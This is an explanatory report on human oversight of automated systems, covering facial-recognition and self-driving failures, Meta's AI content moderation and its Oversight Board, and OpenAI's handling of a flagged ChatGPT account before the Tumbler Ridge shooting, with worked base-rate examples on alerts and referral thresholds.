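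Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The criticism was partly fair, because the detective had ignored obvious signs of a mistake. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and someone else had decided to use it in a mostly Black city despite its known weakness on Black faces. The city settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

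An operator can also be partly to blame when the job was close to impossible. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had been watching a video on a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

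The AI Act reduces this risk by placing its duties, and its fines, on providers and deployers. It does not stop an employer from disciplining the overseer afterwards, as Detroit did. It leaves victims to rely mostly on other laws. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for them to claim damages, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues observe that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a part, which would have given companies a reason to say that one did.

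## Content moderation at Meta: automated enforcement and the Oversight Board

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts stay on a platform. The EU regulates it under the Digital Services Act, which allows platforms to remove posts automatically but not to decide users' complaints by automated means alone.

Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items every quarter, so most never reach a human reviewer. Meta funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, which has heard appeals from a few of these users since 2020. Despite its name, the Board is a human review board, not an oversight committee, so it cannot stop Meta from launching a system.

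### One video's route through the layers

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short deepfake, a realistic video fabricated with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes what happened to the video, and the table shows this alongside the information available to each layer of Meta's system.

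| Layer | What it has to go on | How long it takes | The councillor's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | The post and the account's behaviour | Often acts before anyone complains | Stayed up |
| Ranking of reports | Estimates of harm, spread and likelihood of a violation | Automatic, but a low-ranked report may never reach a person | Two reports, neither passed to a person |
| Human moderator | The post, the report and Meta's internal guidance | Under two days in a Brazilian case from 2023 | No moderator saw it |
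| Internal appeal | The same post again | A week in one account case | Two appeals, neither passed to a person |
| Oversight Board | The post, Meta's reasons and public comments | 119 days from selection to decision | Removal |

Since January 2025, Meta has aimed its automated detection at the most serious violations, such as terrorism and drug sales, and has reviewed lesser ones only when a user reports them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. A false quotation attributed to a local politician would probably be reviewed only if someone reported it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that abusive comments about US lawmakers on Facebook tripled after the change, according to the OECD summary *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). Meta also relaxed some of its speech rules at the same time, so it is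 unclear how much of the increase came from the reduced automation.

Meta's ranking system decides which reports a person will read, and some are never read. *Image of gender based violence* (Oversight Board, 2024) describes a Facebook post that mocked a woman's serious injury. A user reported it three times in February 2023, but the system closed the report after 48 hours without review, and the post stayed up for nearly two years. Posts that Meta's own software detects can also go unreviewed. In a case about AI-generated sexual impersonation that the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, the software had flagged the post a day after it appeared, but the ranking system did not send it to a human.

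Moderators who review a post follow internal guidance that can differ from the public rules. In one case, Meta's guidance required reviewers to remove any post that identified a person masturbating in public, even if the poster meant to condemn the act. The Oversight Board pointed out in *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*, however, that the public policy recognised that survivors may need to share their experiences.

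Human reviewers can also miss violations. Two days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became Brazil's president in January 2023, a user posted a video of a general urging people to besiege Congress. Four people reported it. Seven moderators reviewed it within two days and none found a violation, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board criticizes Meta for refusing to take down Brazilian pro-insurrection video* (2023). Rioters broke into Congress and two other government buildings that same week. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board shortlisted the case.

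### Replacing moderators with models

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would put AI first only where the technology had done better than existing methods in every test, and that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

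The early results came from tasks that suit software well and differ in kind from judging whether a political joke breaks a rule. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a person.

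Large language models replaced people in about half of Meta's content review requests in 2025, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputed the report's suggestion that it was trying to save money. It trains the models on human reviewers' past decisions, so the models could repeat mistakes that reviewers made regularly.

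Meta then laid off 8,000 employees, including almost the entire team that had judged accounts and handled the appeals, according to eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026). In November The Guardian published interviews with Meta employees, who said that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size. One called them "skeleton teams", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

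Users have noticed the difference most when they lose an account. Meta banned a woman in Portugal who runs a business with her husband, saying she had broken its fraud rules. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta did not say in its reply whether a person had made the final decision, as the company had promised in March.

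### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The figures come from internal tests, and Meta has not explained how it ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages they covered.

Even if both figures are right, they do not show that fewer people lose posts wrongly. A "mistake" can be a miss or a false alarm, and the total can fall while false alarms rise. Here is an invented example with 1,000 violating posts among harmless ones.

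| | People | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 700 | 770 | 10% more |
| Violations missed | 300 | 230 | 23% fewer |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 118 | 18% more |
| All mistakes | 400 | 348 | 13% fewer |

In this example, the AI matches both of Meta's percentages but removes more harmless posts than people did. If people had wrongly removed 700 harmless posts instead of 100, the AI would have wrongly removed about 9% fewer than they did. The result depends on the mix of errors people made, which Meta has not published.

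A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision will still make more mistakes in total once it makes about 15% more decisions. Meta's employees made a similar point when they said that the AI acts much faster than a person, so each fault reaches more users.

Meta also reports in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted in a quarter. That is close to a false-alarm rate, because nearly everything people post is harmless. If people posted 200 billion items, the 0.1% ceiling would allow up to 200 million wrongful removals. The figure doesn't give the share of removals that were wrong, which a user whose post was removed would need to judge how likely an appeal is to be justified. For a short time in late 2025, a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

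The other main disagreement is about language. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can recognize slang and regional code words. Its employees say the systems misread context, especially outside English. The Oversight Board (2024) had warned two years earlier that poor command of language and context leads to both wrongful removals and missed violations. Publishing error rates by language would do much to settle the disagreement.

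### The No Kings account and Lula's advertisements

On 17 October 2026, with protests against President Donald Trump planned across the United States, Meta's software took down the Instagram account of No Kings, the movement behind them. Meta restored the account and apologised. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed automated systems that react to "very high frequencies" of posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*. Stone also wrote that the spike was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

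Neither explanation involves anything No Kings had written. The software seems to have reacted to the account's behavior, whereas Meta's 13% figure concerns how well its models apply content policies. Even a model that read posts better than any moderator might not prevent this kind of error.

Meta has a safeguard for such accounts, called cross-check. The company can list important civic organisations so that a person reviews a case before Meta seriously limits their part in a political event. The Board said that No Kings should have been on the list and that human review would probably have prevented the error. Cross-check escalates cases based on who holds the account, so a little-known activist with the same unusual activity would get no human review.

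Meta wrongly deactivated some of Lula's advertisements during his successful re-election campaign against Flávio Bolsonaro in Brazil. Meta blamed technical errors that were not confined to Brazil. Lula's campaign accused the company of hiding his content to help Bolsonaro, which Meta denied. On 19 October, six days before the run-off, Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to show that it was treating the candidates equally, and later that week it doubled a daily fine. A coalition of Brazilian rights groups sent Meta a formal notice on the same day demanding that it acknowledge flaws in its advertising, moderation and AI systems, according to Global Voices' *The Brazilian left’s quest to ‘tame’ Meta* (2026).

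The Board responded on 20 October with a public statement about "recurrent enforcement failures". It said that Meta should have referred the problem with Lula's advertising account to an internal specialist team, according to Jovem Pan's *Comitê da Meta aponta ‘falhas recorrentes’ na moderação de conteúdo eleitoral*. The Board acted quickly by its own standards, but its statement was not binding, whereas the court could set a one-day deadline and fine Meta for missing it.

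It is hard to tell how common such errors are. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 incidents of apparent online censorship in the first half of 2026. Infobae puts 514 of them on Meta's platforms, while other reports attribute all 657 to Meta. Even the lower figure gives a monthly rate nearly five times that of 2025, when the group counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms. But a campaign group receives more reports as it becomes better known, and not every case was an error. Meta said that most of its account removals in Brazil had followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

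Employees told The Guardian that even insiders often cannot tell why Meta's moderation system made a particular decision. The system combines language models with older filters, and thousands of constantly changing factors affect how it ranks and classifies a post. Some employees suspected that this opacity was useful to the company because it drew attention away from contentious political choices. Meta denies enforcing its rules selectively. Neither side can prove its case about a given takedown without records that outsiders can read.

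### How the Oversight Board works

The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Meta pays for the Board and has extended its funding through 2028, as Perez (2026) reported in *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency*. Meta will therefore decide whether the Board continues after 2028.

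A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can appeal to the Board, which chooses its cases. It prefers those that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). After the Board selects a case, the public has 14 days to comment. Once the Board decides, Meta has seven days to comply and 60 days to respond to any recommendations. The Board can expedite urgent cases, and in December 2023 it decided two about the Israel-Hamas war in 12 days.

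The Board decides few of the appeals it receives. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million and published 12 full decisions, or roughly one for every 108,000 appeals. It has since added short decisions for cases in which Meta admits its mistake. A case it announced on 18 June 2026 was numbered 43rd for the year, which suggests a pace of about 90 a year. At that pace, the Board would hear fewer than one in 1,000 appeals even if appeals had fallen to a tenth of the 2022 figure.

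Because the Board picks difficult and important cases, the share in which it overrules Meta is not an estimate of Meta's error rate. Choosing such cases also makes its recommendations more valuable, since a case that exposes a bad rule may represent thousands of others.

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations and said it was implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. This is a generous count, because exploring a recommendation may lead to nothing. In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Neither Meta nor the Board is a neutral judge of its own influence, and a simple count gives a reworded notification the same weight as a change to how reports are ranked.

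### The deepfake decisions of September 2026

The Board selected the case of the councillor's video on 21 May 2026. Meta's staff then examined the post, apparently for the first time, and concluded it should stay up without an AI label. They read the fabricated quotation as a claim about some refugees, whereas the hateful conduct rule covers attacks on a whole group. They also thought the video was meant as comedy and was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

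On 17 September the Board overturned that decision. The majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crime and was therefore hate speech. A minority thought that the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserves more protection. Under Meta's misinformation rule, most members would have kept the video up with a "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder label and others would have removed it.

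The councillor and one other person had reported the video under Meta's rule against bullying and harassment. The Board found no violation of that rule, because the rule gives public figures less protection than private individuals. A moderator who checked only the rule cited in the reports would therefore have left the video up.

The second case concerned a young Muslim woman in Europe who had appeared on the news as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Someone altered the footage to show her announcing that she had been appointed to an official health role, exercising absurdly, and eating junk food while giving dietary advice. A user reported the post and then appealed, but Meta's ranking system did not send either the report or the appeal to a human reviewer.

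When the Board asked, Meta defended the outcome by citing the text of its rules. Its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private individuals only if they report the post themselves, and this woman had not. The ban also covers changes to how a person looks but not to what they appear to do. The Board still ordered Meta to remove the video under the bullying rule, and recommended extending the ban on manipulated imagery to invented words and actions.

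In both cases the lack of human review was only part of the problem. Meta's specialists examined the posts after the Board had selected them, with plenty of time and a good reason to be careful, and still decided to leave them up. More moderators applying the same rules would probably not have changed either result. The Board could change the results because it interpreted one rule more broadly than Meta did and could criticise another.

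The Oversight Board's orders did little to limit the spread of the videos. The video of the councillor had been online for about ten months. The video of the campaigner was one of a series of fakes, some with tens of millions of views, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) promises action on identical posts in the same context where it is technically and operationally possible, so a different fake of the same woman would need a new report.

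The Board made 12 recommendations across the two cases, including wider use of the "High Risk AI" label, less distribution for posts that carry it and tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. It also asked Meta to prioritize reports about AI content, as Bell reported in *Oversight Board Says Meta's Rules For AI Deepfakes* (2026). Of the 12, that recommendation most directly addresses why nobody had looked at either video, but it would take more of the moderators' time while Meta is cutting their numbers.

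### Appeals Centre Europe: more cases, less power

The Digital Services Act also lets EU users take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body. One is Appeals Centre Europe, which began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. The business owner in Portugal whose appeal Meta refused could probably have gone there.

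Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
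| Saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Did not receive the content and ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases that it could review. This figure leaves out every post that nobody disputed, so it doesn't measure the platforms' error rate. Treating it as one would repeat the mistake of the insurers' critics who relied on successful appeals.

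Many of the cases also came from organisations that look for hate speech. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 cases from three such groups and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. Excluding these cases would lower the overall disagreement rate from 59% to roughly 54%. About half of all the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, so the overall rate mostly reflects failures to remove posts rather than wrongful removals. For removed posts, the rate was 52%, based on fewer than 600 cases.

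Disagreement is not always proof of an error. The Oversight Board's members had months to consider one video and still disagreed on whether it was hate speech.

The figure shows that many doubtful decisions survive the platforms' own complaints procedures, and the differences between categories suggest where moderation is weak. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, mostly hateful ones in Slovak, that platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. The centre found violations in 84% of those it reviewed. These disputes predate most of Meta's switch to AI enforcement, so they do not refute its claims about languages. If the new systems are as good as Meta says, digiQ should find much less to report next year.

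There is hardly any evidence on account bans. Users sent the centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre then ruled for the user by default, without judging the case. Across all the cases the centre decided, the platforms were wrong in 17% if their original decisions were sound in all 7,378 default rulings, and in 88% if those decisions were all errors.

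Platforms don't have to follow the centre's rulings, though the law requires them to engage in good faith. Meta restored an artistic nude to a Czech photographer's page about three months after the photographer complained. But of more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from the three campaign groups, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The centre has reviewed 20 of them and ruled against Meta every time, but several of the comments were still online when it published its report.

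### What a small board can change

The Oversight Board handles about a hundredth as many cases as Appeals Centre Europe and cannot correct errors one by one at Meta's scale, so its usefulness depends on the effects its work has beyond individual cases.

When the Oversight Board selects a case, somebody senior at Meta has to look at the post and explain the decision, and the company has often reversed itself at that point, as it did with a post mocking an injured woman. In a case about explicit deepfakes of an Indian public figure, Meta's system had closed both the report and the appeal without review, and the company admitted its error only after the Board took the case. In another, the Board asked who was behind a page that had posted a deceptive AI video, and Meta disabled three linked accounts, according to the Oversight Board (2026). This helps the users whose cases the Board selects,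 but it also suggests that Meta would remove many similar posts if it reviewed them carefully.

Public reasons are more useful to outsiders than a model that has learned from past decisions, because users, journalists and legislators can argue about the rules those reasons reveal. Few people would have known that Meta's protection against manipulated images depends on victims reporting the post themselves, or that it does not cover invented actions, if the company had not had to defend its decision on the campaigner's video. The Oversight Board has also said, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, that platforms should tell users whether and how AI was involved in a penalty.

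A single Oversight Board case can also correct a mistake that software has repeated many times. Meta keeps a bank of forbidden images and automatically removes uploads that match them. A reviewer once wrongly added a Colombian political cartoon to the bank. Of the 215 people who appealed the resulting removals, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up one of the cases, according to Robertson, in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken*. Meta could have found the error itself by checking which removals were repeatedly overturned on appeal, but the Board made it look for the cause.

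Changes to rules can have even wider effects. After a 2022 Board decision on protests in Iran, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%. Following other advice from the Board, Meta now tells nearly all affected users when it restricts a post for breaking local law (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

None of this helps much when timing is crucial. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, and the Board later accepted a case about it. By the time the Board dropped the case the following May, Magyar was prime minister and the user had deleted the post, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Complaints that cannot wait months need a person inside Meta with the authority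 to reverse the software's decisions, and Meta has been cutting the teams that do this work.

The Board also can't force a company to assess its own performance. After the January 2023 riots in Brazil, it asked Meta to develop a framework for evaluating its work on elections and to publish the results. It referred to that request again in its October 2026 statement, a few days before the country's next presidential run-off.

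## ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: a machine alert and a human decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a worrying ChatGPT account to human reviewers, who read the conversations and disagreed about whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the user but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a town of about 2,400. Five of the victims were students at the secondary school. The shooter also died.

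### From the alert to the ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. An automated system flagged the shooter's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. According to the letter, the company did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

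OpenAI does not report most of the users it bans for violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), so it can ban someone without reporting them and still be consistent. But employees disagreed about this case. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen of them examined the messages, according to a summary by Financial Express. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for involving them. The company's leaders decided not to inform the authorities.

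The banned user kept access to ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

### Who overruled whom

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and government policy, overruled the investigators. One teacher alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in Lehane's chain of command made the decision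 and that Altman ratified it.

The complaint makes that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning the plaintiff believes it but lacks first-hand knowledge. Lehane is not a defendant. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department both report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part.

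This denial is firm about Lehane and motive, but it leaves open whether other leaders rejected a recommendation from the investigators, roughly as the Journal described. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the province, which sued on 21 September, also alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and leaders declined. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*), but his apology doesn't establish who made the decision or whether it broke any law.

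| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI | Established |
| About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police | The Wall Street Journal | Reported |
| The investigators recommended a referral and leaders refused | Plaintiffs; the Journal describes something similar | Alleged, no court finding |
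| The global affairs team made the decision | Plaintiffs | Alleged, and OpenAI denies it |
| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia | Alleged, and hard to prove either way |

Managers may have good reasons to overrule a reviewer. Suppose any one of 12 reviewers could refer a case to the police, and each wrongly favoured referral in 5% of harmless cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one reviewer would refer a harmless user 46% of the time. Somebody has to settle disagreements, and that person should have read the file, understand how to assess threats and have no stake in the answer. The allegation about the global affairs team is serious because a public relations team has a stake. A legal team may have one too, because it has to consider the company's liability.

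OpenAI seems to give its lawyers a large role. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, testified in November 2026 that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. He was speaking at a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024.

### "Credible and imminent"

A company spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". "Credible" refers to how likely the harm is, and "imminent" to how soon it would come. A user could be very likely to attack someone in eight months and still not meet the requirement for imminence.

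Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense because police normally need a legal order to obtain someone's private messages, and an emergency justifies going without one. OpenAI (2026) applies similar reasoning to government requests for user data. Without valid legal process, it releases data only if it sincerely believes that someone could die or be badly hurt in an emergency. But a warning is most useful well before an attack, when police have time to make inquiries, so a strict imminence test excludes some of the cases in which a referral could do the most good.

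In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff were already arguing about the threshold for referring users to police. Investigators, lawyers and staff from operations and product policy met to work out criteria from about ten cases, according to the Journal's later reporting, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, as Altman had internally, and the company warned that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

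In one of the debated cases, OpenAI did not report a teenager in Texas, and employees knew of no violence by that teenager when the Journal published its account. Neither that outcome nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting proves whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had at the time, which in the Tumbler Ridge case was June. Judging the reporting threshold fairly requires looking at all the cases, both above and below it.

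### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when it looks for something very rare. Let p be the share of users who are a real threat, r the share of those threats that the software catches, and f the false-alarm rate. Out of all users, the software correctly flags a share p·r and wrongly flags a share (1−p)·f. The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

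p·r / (p·r + (1−p)·f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in a million is a real threat. The software catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users. Among 100 million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 threats and about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one alert in 1,100 would point to a real threat.

Even if the software caught all 100 threats, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth, 0.01%, would instead raise the share to about one in 112. OpenAI made a similar improvement in November 2026 with a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be correct, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

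The usual remedy is to add human reviewers. OpenAI says trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, then dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. In the invented example, suppose the first reviewers escalate 80% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms, and the investigators then refer to the police 75% of the real threats and 5% of the false alarms that reach them.

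| Stage | Real threats passed on | Harmless users passed on | Share that are real | Threats missed so far, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 10 |
| First reviewers | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 28 |
| Investigators | 54 | 50 | 52% | 46 |

The police would receive 104 referrals instead of 100,090, and about half would be real threats. But missed threats would rise from 10 to 46, because each stage receives only the cases the previous one passed on, as with the two checks in Claude Code's auto mode.

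The arithmetic explains why OpenAI can't send every alert to the police. It is a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025, because by the time a dozen employees are discussing a case, the software and at least one reader have already flagged it. In the invented example, such a case is about 75 times as likely to be real as a fresh alert. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true figures, and the company may not know them either, since it rarely learns what became of the users it did not report.

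### Police knew things that OpenAI did not

Financial Express reported that RCMP officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and at one point had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations and account details, and the police did not have the conversations.

Combining the two can be very valuable. In the example, the first reviewers pass on 72 real threats for every 1,000 harmless users, so the chance that a case is real is 6.7%. Suppose police records show earlier visits and removed firearms ten times as often for real threats as for harmless users. Among people with such a record, there would be 720 real threats for every 1,000 harmless users, and that chance would rise to about 42%.

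This is a reason to lower the threshold if referrals go first to a police unit that checks its records before sending anyone. Most of the distress that worried OpenAI comes from a police visit. Checking records still intrudes on users' privacy, because the police learn about private conversations that were mostly harmless, and the user may not know.

### A missed warning or a needless visit

The right threshold depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless police visit. If stopping one attack is worth V needless visits, a referral is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1/(1+V). Someone who would accept 50 needless visits to stop one attack should refer any case with more than about a 2% chance of being real. In the example, the cases that the first reviewers escalate have a 6.7% chance of being real, so they would all qualify.

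But a referral doesn't always stop an attack. If the police would prevent only one in five of the attacks they hear about, a correct referral is worth ten visits instead of 50, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The same cases would then need closer review before a referral. People who agree on the value of a life can therefore disagree about referrals if they expect different results from the police.

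It is uncertain whether the police would have acted on a warning from OpenAI. British Columbia's lawyers assert that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But officers already knew the household and had once taken the firearms away. The Southport killer had been referred three times to Prevent, the British government's anti-terrorism programme, and the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. A warning from OpenAI would have given the RCMP another chance to act, and the strongest evidence about whether they would have taken it is in police files.

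Large numbers of weak referrals could make the police worse at handling the strong ones. YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, told the Southport Inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the platform removes would be impractical. His argument is persuasive for hate speech, which YouTube removes in huge volumes every day, but much less so for the few hundred cases a year that a company's own investigators consider dangerous.

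Referring people who are no threat to the police also harms them, but that harm is harder to count. Police may visit a teenager who writes dark fiction, with lasting effects on the family. Someone frightened by their own thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have pointed them to help. These people seldom sue or appear in the news, so public pressure after a shooting pushes a company towards more referrals, much as its lawyers may have pushed it towards fewer before.

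### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. A rule that required all three would miss many attackers. For example, if attackers mentioned each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, only about 22% would mention all three. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

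O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Because the outcome of that case is already known, a better test is how many other accounts from that summer would also qualify, and what became of those users. O'Leary also dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, the June 2025 account might have reached the police in time. The company has since undertaken a review of past cases, according to a statement from the AI minister's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

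OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal reported for 2025. The two figures may not count the same things, and the number of ChatGPT users may also have changed. But user growth alone is unlikely to explain an increase of that size, so OpenAI is almost certainly reporting cases that it would not have reported in 2025.

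The total does not show whether the new threshold is better. OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome, so 200 referrals could include 100 real threats or only two. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples. A useful report would include how many referrals led the police to act, and how many users OpenAI investigated closely but did not refer.

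OpenAI has also added steps between a ban and a call to the police. Since July it has told parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking the rules on violence. It plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and to pause the account if this keeps happening. These steps are much less harmful to an innocent user than a police visit, so OpenAI can take them on weaker evidence.

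### Whether the law requires a report

US law already requires companies to report the images of child sexual abuse they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. At the latest pace, it would make about 400 violence referrals in six months.

The duty works for images partly because the image is itself evidence of a crime, and a reviewer can usually recognise one. A conversation about violence may come from someone planning an attack, writing a novel or having a bad day, and the reviewer has to predict what that person will do. If a law required companies to report every such conversation, the police would have to sort through them instead of the company, with something like the 100,000 false alarms in the invented example.

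Courts have imposed a narrower duty on therapists. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a psychotherapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California under California law, and no court has yet applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company, according to Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Although OpenAI is not a therapist, it had read the conversations and had the user's name and email address, and its privacy policy let it decide whether to share data with the authorities to protect the public.

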